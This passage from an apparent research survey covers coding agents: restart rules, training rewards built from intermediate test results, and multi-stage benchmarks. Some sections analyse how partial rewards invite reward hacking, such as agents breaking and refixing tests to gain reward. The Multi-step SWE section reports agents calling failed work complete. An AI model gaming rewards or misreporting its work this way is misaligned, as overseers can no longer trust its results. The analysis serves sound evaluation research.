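Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on runs with first-mistake labels and had it choose among several finished attempts at each task. This raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 75.6% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to 78.0%. The result doesn't show that the labels can guide a restart, because choosing a finished run doesn't require finding the step where another run failed.

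### When a restart helps

A restart is worthwhile if a fresh attempt within the remaining budget is more likely to succeed than the current one. Shen and colleagues estimated the result of restarting at the first step where a fresh run's advantage was at least 0.10, and compared it with the results of other rules. The figures are for an average run on the tasks that the 47 failed runs came from.

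| When the agent restarts | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.44 |
| First step where a fresh run has an advantage of at least 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Step with the largest drop in V | 0.56 |
| Point of no return | 0.53 |
| Step marked by a language model | 0.36 to 0.41 |
| Always after step 10 | 0.37 |

This comparison is biased in favour of the rules based on V. The researchers had measured V only in failed runs, so they assumed that these rules would never interrupt a successful one. But they counted false alarms against the language models. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, and restarting such a run can throw away a solution. In practice, a rule based on V would probably raise some false alarms too.

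To check their estimates, the researchers ran 240 new attempts from the restart points of 30 failed runs, allowing each attempt only the steps that remained. The agent succeeded in 39% of the attempts, compared with the 45% they had predicted for restarting and the 26% they had estimated for continuing. The 26% may be somewhat too low because they chose restart points where continuing looked unpromising, but the 13-point gap between restarting and continuing is large.

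The results for the labels were similar with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Across 60 failed runs, V did not drop at 63% of the labels. Restarting by the same rule raised the model's expected success rate by only 0.05, because the model rarely solves a task quickly from a fresh start.

The measured values are useful mainly as a reference for judging methods that use less compute to predict when to restart. The method itself is impractical for running an agent because it requires hundreds of continuations and the hidden tests to grade them, and a developer with both would often already have a passing patch.

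### What a failing test result can't settle

Jain and Vedam tried to make restart decisions with much less information. They ran the hidden fail-to-pass tests after every action and recorded when all of them first passed. Until then, the record contains only failures, and they prove that such a record isn't enough to choose between continuing and restarting.

The argument uses two situations in which the budget allows one more model call. In the first, the current attempt will pass on its next call, while a fresh attempt would need several calls. In the second, an attempt either succeeds on its first call, with probability p, or never succeeds, so only a fresh attempt has a chance. The agent should continue in the first situation and restart in the second, but the test record is the same in both, so a rule based only on that record can't always choose correctly. Even if the rule chooses at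 random with the best possible odds, its success probability in one of the situations will be at least p/(1 + p) below that of the correct choice, or about 0.44 when p is 0.8.

Counting how many tests pass provides more information, but the count may be misleading, as in the renaming example.

Jain and Vedam also show that predicting failure accurately doesn't guarantee a useful restart. Let q be the chance that the current attempt succeeds and p the chance that a fresh one succeeds within the remaining budget. If an alarm goes off in a share τ of the attempts that would fail and a share φ of those that would succeed, restarting at each alarm changes the success rate by

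(1 − q) × τ × p − q × φ × (1 − p)

Restarting the runs that an alarm flags as likely to fail rescues some failures, but it also loses some runs that would have succeeded. Suppose half of all runs would succeed without a restart, and the alarm correctly classifies 90% of the runs that would succeed and 90% of those that would fail. If a fresh attempt has an 80% chance of success, restarting the flagged runs raises the overall success rate by 35 percentage points. If a fresh attempt can't succeed, restarting them lowers the rate by 5 points.

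Their experiments on SymPy, with 194 runs on 19 tasks, show that the effect of restarting depends heavily on the model. In the first part, two models made five attempts at each of seven tasks, with up to 30 model calls per attempt. From these records, the researchers estimated the effect of giving up after 16 calls without a pass and using the other 14 on a fresh attempt. This would have raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by 2.29 points, to 85%, but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 42.29 points, from 69% to 26%, because many of its successful attempts needed more than 16 calls.

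Luna's gain came from a single attempt. Only 6 of its 35 attempts were unfinished after 16 calls, and five of those were on a task it never solved. The sixth was on a task that Luna solved in its other four attempts, each within nine calls. A fresh attempt at that task has a four-in-five chance of passing, so the estimated gain across all 35 attempts is 4/5 × 1/35, or 0.0229.

The rule didn't help on 12 further tasks. Luna solved seven of them within 15 calls on every attempt, so the rule never took effect. On the five harder tasks, Luna's only success in 25 attempts came at call 23, and the rule would have cut that attempt short.

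Jain and Vedam then checked whether their data could show which action was better for a particular task and model at six points in a run. In 103 of these comparisons, at least one attempt was still active, and none of those gave a statistically conclusive answer. This reflects the small amount of data more than the merits of restarting. Each task had only five attempts, and they used a strict test that accounted for all 156 planned comparisons. Under that test, it would take 90 attempts without a success to show that the chance of success is below 10%.

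### Predicting failure from the log

Evidence from a much larger dataset gives less support for restarting from scratch. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and scaffold. Many tasks had several attempts, so they could test whether the beginning of a run distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones on the same task.

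After 20,000 tokens, the predictors ranked a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They included a small language model trained specifically to tell such pairs apart. By then, 88% of the active runs in the largest dataset had run a test and 33% had made an edit. Accuracy on that dataset reached only 54% after 40,000 tokens. One predictor reached 61% when comparing runs on different tasks, mainly because it could partly recognise which tasks were hard. A monitor tested only on runs from different tasks could therefore seem to detect failing runs when it was mostly detecting difficult tasks.

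Larger models also have trouble recognizing when a run has become unrecoverable. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of terminal runs and asked whether each was already unrecoverable. It identified 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given its requirements.

These results don't contradict the early drops in V, which Shen and colleagues found by running the agent hundreds of times, whereas the predictors used only a log. An agent's chance of success can evidently collapse without leaving much in the log that a monitor can recognise.

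Srinivasan and colleagues also estimated what would happen if agents restarted after 20,000 tokens, with the original and replacement attempts sharing one budget. In 216 of 224 comparisons, continuing solved at least as many tasks as restarting and used no more tokens. For one model in SWE-agent with a 75,000-token limit, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks and used an average of 68,100 tokens, while restarting the less promising half of runs solved 20.7% and used 69,900. The replacement attempt had to repeat the exploration with only 55,000 tokens left, and many attempts need more than that.

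### Keeping the earlier edits

An interrupted agent may have made some useful edits, so a restart needn't discard them all. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) restart the agent from the original code in a new conversation and give it a command for inspecting or applying the earlier edits. The prompt includes a warning that these edits may be wrong.

A small monitor decides when to interrupt the agent. Wang and colleagues trained it on final verdicts and the hidden test results for each intermediate patch, but in use it reads only the issue and recent steps. For Qwen3.5-9B, adding fail-to-pass results to the training increased the share of failing runs it caught from 35.5% to 41.7%, at a setting meant to interrupt 5% of successful runs. The benefit was smaller at most looser settings and disappeared at the loosest. Adding pass-to-pass results as well lowered the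 share to 37.8%. One possible reason, as in the renaming example, is that a fall in pass-to-pass results may only mean that the agent is halfway through a change.

Restarting Qwen3.6-27B with its earlier edits available raised its resolve rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, using alarms meant to interrupt 25% of successful runs. Restarting from scratch after the same alarms raised it to only 66.8%. The two methods differed mainly on interrupted runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The agent failed on 27.5% of these when it started from scratch, but only 8.8% when it could reuse its edits.

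Restarting with the edits achieved this gain using 43.8% more tokens than a single uninterrupted run, and each restart had a fresh budget. Srinivasan and colleagues required both attempts to share one budget, which helps explain why restarts looked so much worse in their study.

Keeping the edits doesn't always help. On tasks where Luna often failed by giving three invalid responses in a row, Jain and Vedam cleared the conversation at that point but kept the edited code. Luna solved none of 20 attempts with this reset, compared with 1 of 20 without it, and the average cost rose by 57%. Luna had to start from its old edits, whereas Wang and colleagues let their agent start from clean code and decide whether to use its earlier edits.

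The timing of the interruption also matters. After the alarm, Wang and colleagues let the agent make its next edit, and they save its changes only once it has gone five steps without another edit. When they saved the changes immediately, they lost 18.8% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, instead of 8.8%, probably because some of the saved edits were incomplete.

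## Training agents on intermediate test results

In the experiments so far, researchers used intermediate test results mainly to measure, stop or restart agents. They can also use these results to train the model that writes the patches.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and the training software scores the attempt, then updates the model to make the actions it took more likely if the score was good and less likely if it was poor. For coding agents, the score is normally 1 if the final patch passes and 0 if it fails.

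### When every attempt fails

To decide whether a score is good, most methods compare several attempts at the same task. The advantage of attempt j is

A_j = r_j − b_j

where r_j is its reward and b_j is the average reward of the other attempts. If one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is 1 and the advantage of each of the others is −1/7. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task, even if one patch was nearly right. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with eight attempts per task. With pass-or-fail rewards, only 47.9% of the groups of attempts had any nonzero advantages.

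A single grade also gives every action in a run the same credit. In the earlier example of Run B, training on the final grade would discourage the two edits that fixed the bug as much as the one that lost the fix. Intermediate scores can help with both problems by ranking failed patches and by giving different credit to different parts of a run.

Some tasks that a model never solves are poor training material, though. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) found that unclear instructions or mismatched tests were much more common among tasks with no successful attempts. Partial credit on such a task may teach the model to satisfy a faulty test.

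Researchers can also rank failed attempts without running more tests. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the model compare pairs of its own failed runs, using the human fix as a guide, and adjusted the runs' rewards by up to 0.15 in either direction. This raised the resolve rate of Qwen3-14B on SWE-bench Verified from 32.1% to 34.7%. But the method ranks whole runs, so it doesn't identify the useful steps within them.

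### Why the plain pass rate misleads

The simplest partial reward is the pass rate, the share of tests that pass. Suppose a task has 2 fail-to-pass tests and 98 pass-to-pass tests. An agent that changes nothing scores 0.98, while an agent that fixes the issue but breaks five old tests scores 0.95. Training on this reward would favour the agent that did nothing.

When Xu and colleagues trained a model on the plain pass rate, it soon became worse than it had been before training, and they stopped the experiment. On a common set of patches, the average penalty for a net loss of working functionality was 3.71 times the average reward for a net gain. In the pass-rate run, 58.3% of the positive advantage went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged.

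They attribute the problem to three imbalances:

- **Repeated tests.** Several tests may check the same behaviour with different inputs, so that behaviour counts several times.
- **Too many old tests.** Most tasks have far more pass-to-pass than fail-to-pass tests, so most of the reward is for leaving things alone.
- **Too many easy tests.** Nearly every attempt passes most of the tests, so progress on a hard one barely changes the score.

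A pandas task in their data shows how repeated tests of one behaviour can skew the pass count. The issue asked for deprecation warnings on three internal classes and for their removal from the module's public names, while an existing function had to keep working. Three tests checked the warnings, and one test checked each of the other two behaviours. One patch added the warnings but failed the other two tests. Another passed those two tests but did not add the warnings. The first patch passed 7 of the 9 tests and the second passed 6, although the second got two of the three behaviours right and the first got only one.

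Partial rewards can cause problems even without a large set of old tests. *COBALT* (2026) studies models that revise a program over several turns. In its early experiments, models rewarded by pass rate learned to keep producing partly correct programs. The final method uses a staged reward for correctness, plus a tenth of the change in pass rate from the best earlier program.

### How CodeLift weights the tests

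CodeLift is a training method that reweights the tests for each group of attempts. Xu and colleagues run all the hidden tests on every final patch. Tests with the same results on every patch form a test group, and patches with the same results on every test form a patch group. A test group's difficulty is the fraction of patch groups that fail it. Its weight is its difficulty divided by the sum of all test groups' difficulties.

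Their example has five attempts. Attempts 1 and 4 have the same results, so there are four patch groups.

| Test group | Attempts that pass | Patch groups that fail | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.3 |
| B | 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.3 |
| C (two tests) | All | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| D | 2 and 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.2 |
| E | 3 and 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.2 |

A patch's score is the total weight of the groups it passes. Attempt 5 scores 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7. The other four score 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, an average of 0.25, so attempt 5 has an advantage of 0.45.

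Tests that every attempt passes have no weight. As the model improves, every attempt passes more of the tests and the weight moves to harder ones, which the researchers describe as an adaptive curriculum. If one attempt later breaks an old test that the others still pass, that test regains weight.

In the pandas example, the three warning tests form one group, and the scores become 0.375 for the first patch and 0.625 for the second. In the 100-test example, suppose the two attempts are the empty patch and the fix that breaks five old tests. The two fail-to-pass tests form one group and the five broken tests another. Each group has a weight of 0.5, so both patches score 0.5. The empty patch no longer scores higher than the flawed fix, but the method still doesn't favor the fix.

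### Credit for intermediate patches

CodeLift also scores patches from the middle of a run. Whenever the agent finishes a self-test, the software saves the patch, whether or not the test passed, because an agent that is testing its work probably has a version worth grading. The software then runs the hidden tests on each saved patch and cuts the run wherever the full list of hidden results has changed since the last cut. Actions after the last cut form the final part.

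Each part of the run gets the credit

A_i = S(s_i) − b

where S(s_i) is the score of the patch at the end of that part, using the weights from the final patches, and b is the average final score of the other attempts. Tests in the same group may disagree on an intermediate patch, so a patch earns the fraction of the group's weight that matches the fraction of tests it passes. In attempt 5, the agent produced a better patch than the one it submitted:

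| Patch at the end of each part | Score | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| First saved patch | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Second saved patch | 0.8 | +0.55 |
| Final patch | 0.7 | +0.45 |

Xu and colleagues also describe a run on NumPy, a numerical library, in which the agent had to make a version parser accept numbers such as 10.0.1. The agent's first change passed all eight tests. The agent then rewrote the whole pattern and broke five of them. Grading only the final patch would give every action a credit of −0.524. CodeLift gives +0.143 to the actions that led to the fix and −0.524 only to the later rewrite.

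The method can also penalise necessary work. In aiohttp, a web library, an agent added a version check but forgot to import a name it used. It added the import later, and all 66 tests passed. The first part of this run still gets −0.857, even though it includes the version check, which remained in the final solution. The same could happen in the earlier renaming example. CodeLift reduces this risk when all the final patches pass the affected tests, because those tests then have no weight.

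Scoring the saved patches, instead of only the final one, changed the credit from zero or negative to positive for 23.4% of the intermediate parts and from positive to negative for 23.9%. This required testing an average of 2.35 more patches per run, on CPUs rather than the GPUs that run the model.

### What the extra credit achieved

Xu and colleagues trained models on 4,455 Python tasks and compared several rewards in SWE-agent. They gave each trained model eight attempts at every task in SWE-bench Verified and at the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set. The table shows pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. The balanced pass rate is the harmonic mean of the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass rates, so it is zero when an agent changes nothing.

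| Training reward | Verified | Pro (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.00% | 12.17% |
| Pass or fail | 34.63% | 16.54% |
| Balanced pass rate | 34.45% | 16.92% |
| Balanced pass rate with snapshot credit | 35.55% | 19.36% |
| CodeLift weights, final patch only | 35.83% | 19.88% |
| CodeLift with snapshot credit | 38.30% | 20.16% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of scoring intermediate patches. Scoring them added 2.47 points on Verified, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.95 to 4.03, but only 0.28 on Pro. With the balanced pass rate, the gain was smaller on Verified (1.10 points) than on Pro (2.44). This reversal has no obvious explanation. The researchers trained each model only once, and their confidence interval covers variation between tasks, not between training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

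The extra credit also applied to few runs. Over 210 training batches, the researchers counted 1,047 intermediate parts in the CodeLift runs, or about one for every hundred runs if every batch had its full 64 tasks with eight attempts each. Most saved patches had the same hidden-test results as a neighbouring version. On a fixed set of runs, snapshot credit raised the share of groups with a nonzero advantage only from 74.99% to 75.02%. Reweighting the tests on final patches, which requires no step-level scoring, therefore provided almost all of the help with tasks that every attempt failed.

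CodeLift also did better than pass-or-fail rewards when the researchers trained a second model, Qwen3-Coder, on a different dataset. Its pass@1 on Pro was about 1 to 1.7 points higher, depending on how they calculated the advantage. They did not test snapshot credit separately in this setting.

### Rewarding changes in the score

Any reward for intermediate progress can encourage an agent to collect the reward without finishing the task. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because it was rewarded for moving toward its goal but not penalised for moving away.

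Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Their method, potential-based shaping, uses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives every state a number. The extra reward for a step from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is a discount applied to later rewards. With no discount, γ is 1 and the rewards over a run are

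(Φ_1 − Φ_0) + (Φ_2 − Φ_1) + … + (Φ_K − Φ_{K−1}) = Φ_K − Φ_0

The intermediate values of Φ cancel when the rewards are added, so the total depends only on the first and last states. If Φ is a test score, an agent that raises it from 0 to 1 and then loses the fix receives +1 and −1, for a total of 0, so it can't accumulate reward by repeatedly making and undoing the same fix.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the potential must also be zero at the end of a run to guarantee that the extra reward never changes which behaviour is best. The extra reward then adds up to −Φ_0, which is the same for every run from the same starting state. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves this for a system that controls a language model agent over a fixed number of steps. However, strict shaping can't rank one failed run above another by total reward. Researchers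 who want to reward a partly correct final patch have to keep its score instead of setting it to zero, and the training goal is then no longer simply to pass all the tests.

CodeLift's credit doesn't have the cancelling property, because it depends on the score after each part of the run rather than on the change in score. In attempt 5, the three credits add up to 1.25. If the original code scores 0, the score changes are +0.5, +0.3 and −0.1, which add up to the final score of 0.7. The last part made the patch worse but still received +0.45, because the result was better than the other attempts.

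CodeLift can reward an agent for reaching a fix and then losing it. In the NumPy run, the damaging rewrite received negative credit only because the other attempts averaged a high score of 0.857. If they had averaged 0.2, with all other scores unchanged, the rewrite would have received +0.13. Even with the actual figures, the average credit over the run would be positive if more than 79% of the model's output came before the agent lost the fix.

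This is less serious than the bicycle riding in circles, because an agent that keeps its fix always gets at least as much credit. In the same hypothetical case, leaving the code alone would have earned +0.8. Xu and colleagues also found that late in training, the pass rate fell less often within CodeLift runs than within runs trained on final patches alone. But they compared only the patches that CodeLift gives credit for, so an agent that ran fewer self-tests would also seem to break its code less often.

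Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, reward changes in the score directly. Their software repeats every code-changing action in a second copy of the environment and runs the hidden tests there while the agent continues working. The potential for the tests is

Φ = p − 0.1 × [b > 0] − 0.5 × b

where p is the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that now pass and b is the fraction of pass-to-pass tests that the agent has broken. The term in brackets is 1 if it has broken any and 0 otherwise. This formula clearly favours a flawed fix over an empty patch, as the 100-test example shows:

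| Scoring rule | No change | Fix that breaks five old tests | Complete fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass rate | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Balanced pass rate | 0 | 0.97 | 1 |
| CodeLift, if these are the three attempts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| SWE-MILE | 0 | 0.87 | 1 |

The researchers multiply each change in Φ by 0.2 and add it to the advantage from the final grade. They add a smaller reward when the agent first finds or reads a relevant file, which gives some credit to steps before the first edit. They also pass part of each reward or penalty back to earlier steps, since an edit usually depends on the search that led to it. With this addition, the credits no longer cancel exactly.

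Another departure from shaping may let an agent earn reward without making progress. When the agent builds a whole repository, Cui and colleagues reward each step by the change in the number of passing tests, limited to between −6 and +3. An agent that broke 12 tests in one edit and fixed them three at a time would lose 6 points and gain 12, for a net gain of 6. The trained agent took fewer steps than agents trained with other methods, so it probably didn't learn to do this.

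On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-MILE raised the resolve rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 53.6% to 63.8%. The rate was 60.7% without the test-based potential and 59.4% without either potential. On SWE-bench Pro, removing the test-based potential lowered the rate from 39.3% to 35.8%. The researchers report the best checkpoint for each method, which probably inflates all of these results slightly. They also discarded groups of attempts that all received the same final grade, so the gains came from assigning credit within runs rather than from learning from tasks that the agent always failed.

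Training can also discourage work after a passing patch. If an agent passes but uses up its step or context limit, SWE-MILE replaces the usual reward of 1 with F/S, where F is the step of the first passing patch and S is the number of steps in the run. This equals one minus the normalized termination lag. An agent that first passes at step 50 and continues to step 200 earns 0.25. But an agent that first passes at step 190 of 200 earns 0.95, so among these runs, finding the solution later earns a higher reward.

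The testing added little delay on ordinary bug fixes. Each attempt included about four intermediate test runs of 7.3 seconds each, but these ran while the agent worked and added only about 2 seconds to the attempt. Building whole repositories took far more testing time, with about 27 test runs per attempt at 309 seconds each. That is more than two hours of testing for an agent that worked for 29 minutes, although four copies of the environment split the test runs between them.

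### Whether training needs feedback on each step

Researchers in automated program repair used partial test scores long before language models. GenProg, introduced by Weimer and colleagues in 2009, makes random changes to a faulty program, keeps the versions that score highest on a weighted count of passed tests, and combines or changes them again. If only one test exposes the bug, nearly every unsuccessful version scores no higher than the original program, so the score does little to guide the search. Most SWE-bench tasks have the same limitation. Qi and colleagues found in 2014 that random search usually needed fewer trial patches than GenProg on the bugs they tested.

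In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared outcome supervision, which uses only the final answer, with process supervision, which uses a judgement of each reasoning step. On school-level problems, final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% for a model trained on final answers and 22.3% for one trained to imitate human solutions. But among solutions with correct answers, 12.4% contained a reasoning mistake under the best method trained directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% under the best one trained with step labels.

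*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared process and outcome supervision on harder problems. Reward models, which score solutions, did significantly better with process supervision at every amount of training data. For a coding agent, intermediate tests are a weaker kind of process supervision than labels on reasoning steps. Those labels record whether the reasoning is valid, but a hidden test result records only what the code does, so an agent can improve its test score by a lucky guess.

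Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcome supervision is not fundamentally much harder to learn from. Suppose the total reward of a run is the sum of hidden rewards for its steps. Given many runs and their totals, a learner can fit step rewards that add up to the right totals, then train on them as if someone had labelled each step. The error in predicting a policy's total reward is at most proportional to

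H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of runs, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage and is large if the new policy often takes actions in situations that the recorded runs rarely include.

Under the theorem, the amount of data needed grows polynomially with the length of a run, not exponentially. Even so, keeping this bound constant for runs ten times as long takes a thousand times as many runs, all else equal, although the bound may overestimate what a learner needs. Coverage is also a problem for coding agents. If a state includes the whole conversation, almost every state is new, and C can become enormous. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for a common way of training language models, in which each state contains all the preceding text. The theorem therefore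 shows that step labels aren't always necessary, but they could still greatly reduce the data needed in practice.

The same paper also shows which step rewards are safe to use. The Q-function is the expected result after an action. The advantage function subtracts the expected result before the action, so it measures whether the action helped. The researchers prove that training on any policy's advantage function preserves the best policy, while training on a Q-function can lead to a worse one. CodeLift's score grades the current code instead of predicting the final result, so it isn't a Q-function, but it has a similar weakness. An action that starts from good code can receive a high reward even if it makes the code slightly worse.

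In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of an action by restarting the agent, without grading any intermediate patch. They choose up to four steps in each run. For each step, they restart the agent there, have it take a different action and let it continue to the end. The original action's credit is the final grade of the original run minus that of the alternative run. This resembles measuring a change in prefix value, but it uses one continuation per step instead of dozens, so each estimate is very noisy. The method can credit decisions made before the first edit, and it can provide a signal when every original attempt fails, if an alternative passes.

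With this method, Qwen3-14B resolved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 36.4% after training on final grades alone. The restarts increased computing time from 188 to 321 hours on H100 graphics processors. When the researchers trained the model on final grades alone for the same amount of time, it resolved only 36.7%, so the extra computing doesn't explain the gain.

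## Benchmarks that test at set checkpoints within a task

Training on intermediate test results has the same weakness as measuring with them, because the tests may run while an agent is halfway through a sound change. Some benchmark designers avoid this by dividing a task into stages. The agent receives one request at a time, and the benchmark tests the code only after the agent decides it has finished that request, so it would never grade the half-finished renaming in the earlier example.

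A drawback of set checkpoints is that someone has to choose the stages. The agent also has to know about them, since it has no reason to keep the code working at a point that nobody mentioned. The list of stages therefore gives the agent a plan that it would otherwise have had to make for itself. Designers have less influence over this plan if they take the stages from a project's real history, but the agent still has to follow it. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) takes this approach, with 98 milestones from seven open-source projects.

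### Stages that take hours

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) built 69 tasks with 5 to 15 stages each, for a total of 574 stages. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then upgrades it release by release, from Lua 5.1 to 5.5. In others, it moves an old web application to newer versions of its framework or speeds up a library one group of functions at a time. The agent has two to four hours for each stage and always continues from its own earlier code.

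After each stage, a program called a verifier tests a copy of the code in a separate container. It checks whether the code meets the new requirements and, in most tasks, whether earlier behaviour still works. If a new release deliberately changes old behaviour, the verifier checks for the new behaviour instead. The reward for a stage is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. In the optimisation tasks, the code must produce correct output and run faster than a reference solution. A run solves its task only if it earns a reward of 1 at every stage.

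Nine models attempted each task four times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its stages but solved only 18.5% of its tasks, and 38 of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. The table shows how success changed between the first and last fifths of a task.

| | First fifth of the stages | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that had passed every stage so far, all models | 34.9% | 9.0% |
| Runs that had passed every stage so far, Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.7% | 19.2% |
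| Stages passed, all models | 40.7% | 27.8% |

The first two rows could not rise, because a run that fails one stage never counts again. The last row is better evidence that later stages are harder for agents, but its decline is much smaller.

The all-stages rule hides some recoveries. In one task, the agent writes a tool that executes Ethereum transactions, then updates it for 13 later versions of the network's rules. Only three of the 36 runs passed the 13th stage, and those three solved the task. Six runs passed the 14th stage, so three had recovered from a failure. The binary reward also hides partial success. In 88.2% of the failed optimisation stages, the code produced correct output but wasn't fast enough.

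Agents rarely failed for lack of time, since only 12% of failed stages came within five minutes of their time limit. In 52% of failed stages, the agent's final report described the work as complete and named no shortcoming. Stages with such a report still failed verification 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all stages. In one run, a web page layout engine passed every public test but sized floating elements incorrectly. The public tests included only 2 layouts of that kind, compared with 22 in the hidden tests.

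### Inherited errors or harder stages

Zeng and colleagues found that agents passed 70.2% of stages that followed a pass, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure, so passes and failures cluster strongly within runs. If Claude Opus 5.5 had an independent 56.8% chance of passing each stage, it would complete even a five-stage task only 6% of the time.

Inherited errors would produce this pattern, but so would a mix of easy and hard tasks, or of strong and weak models. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving an agent the same later stage twice, once with its own earlier code and once with correct code. Zeng and colleagues leave this for future work. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) includes both conditions for its 227 stages. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a similar comparison between code from the project's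 developers and code from an agent.

Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, made this comparison with 80 pull requests in 15 chains. They also tried giving the agent all the requirements in a chain at once and testing the code at the end. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could see test failures and try again in all three settings:

| How the agent received the work | Pull requests completed | Average cost per chain |
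|---|---|---|
| One at a time, starting from the developers' code | 53 of 80 | $14.27 |
| One at a time, starting from its own code | 35 of 80 | $21.46 |
| All at once | 36 of 80 | $47.08 |

The agent completed 22.5 percentage points fewer pull requests when it had to build on its own work. Part of this loss came from the agent keeping its earlier conversation, rather than from bad code. A second model classified the 45 failures and attributed 20 to the agent working on an earlier request again. In one case, the agent was supposed to fix a bug in how pandas reads nested data but instead rewrote a feature from two requests before.

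### Code quality as the program grows

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints. Each checkpoint starts a new conversation, so the agent keeps only the code it has already written. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The tool handles only Python at first. Later checkpoints add two more languages, then searching by code structure, then automatic fixes and finally three further languages. An agent that ties its first version to Python has to rewrite much of it later. The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, and the tests stay hidden, so that such decisions are left to the agent.

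The researchers report three scores for each checkpoint. The strict score requires every test to pass, including those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated score leaves out the earlier tests, and the core score counts only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows directly. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, at 14.8%, and scored 28.1% on isolated and 66.8% on core. It passed all the new tests at 55 checkpoints, but at 26 of those it failed at least one older test. It may have broken the older behaviour or never got it right. None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem.

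Orlanski and colleagues also measure two aspects of code quality that tests can miss. Verbosity is the fraction of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complicated functions. Each function has a mass of

complexity × √(lines of code)

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines has a mass of 72. If the rest of the program consists of four functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each, their combined mass is 48, and erosion is 72/120, or 0.6.

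Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Erosion also rose in 53% of 473 human-written Python repositories, but its average level was half that in the agents' code. Erosion grew about five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' code as it did per sampled commit in the human code. This comparison is rough because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a commit may change a few lines.

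Cleaner code did not lead to better test results. When the researchers added instructions to avoid wasteful and over-engineered code, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the number of checkpoints it passed under the strict score fell from 29 to 18. The baseline was the model's best run with the ordinary prompt, which may make the drop look larger than it is. The problems have only three to eight checkpoints, perhaps too few for a better design to improve the results.

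### Regressions over long histories

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on regressions, where a change breaks a test that used to pass. Each of its 100 tasks starts from one version of a real project and aims for a later one, with an average of 233 days and 71 commits between them. The agents work in up to 20 rounds rather than retracing those commits. In each round, an architect agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, which a programmer agent then carries out. What each round covers therefore depends on the current state of the code, and the tests are used to guide the work as well as grade it.

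The score after each round, called normalized change, compares the number of passing tests n with the number at the start, n₀, and the number in the target version, n*:

- (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀
- (n − n₀) / n₀ if n is lower

Suppose 100 tests pass at the start and 120 pass in the target version. Code that passes 110 scores 0.5, and code that passes 90 scores −0.1. The overall score is an average across rounds, which can be weighted toward later rounds.

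An agent that fixes ten tests and breaks ten others scores 0, the same as one that changes nothing, so Chen and colleagues report regressions separately. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions in every round on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, did so on more than half.

This measure is demanding because a single broken test in any round counts, even if the agent fixes it in the next round. An agent with a 7% chance of causing a regression in each round would complete 20 rounds without a regression only 23% of the time. Stronger models also tend to finish in fewer rounds, which gives them fewer opportunities to break something.

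### How early agents fail, and how much test results help

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how long an agent can continue before its first failure. The agent builds a web server that stores and returns data, then receives up to 100 change requests, each combining five changes such as adding a field or renaming a type of record. A program generates both the requests and the tests. If the server fails any test after a request, the run ends.

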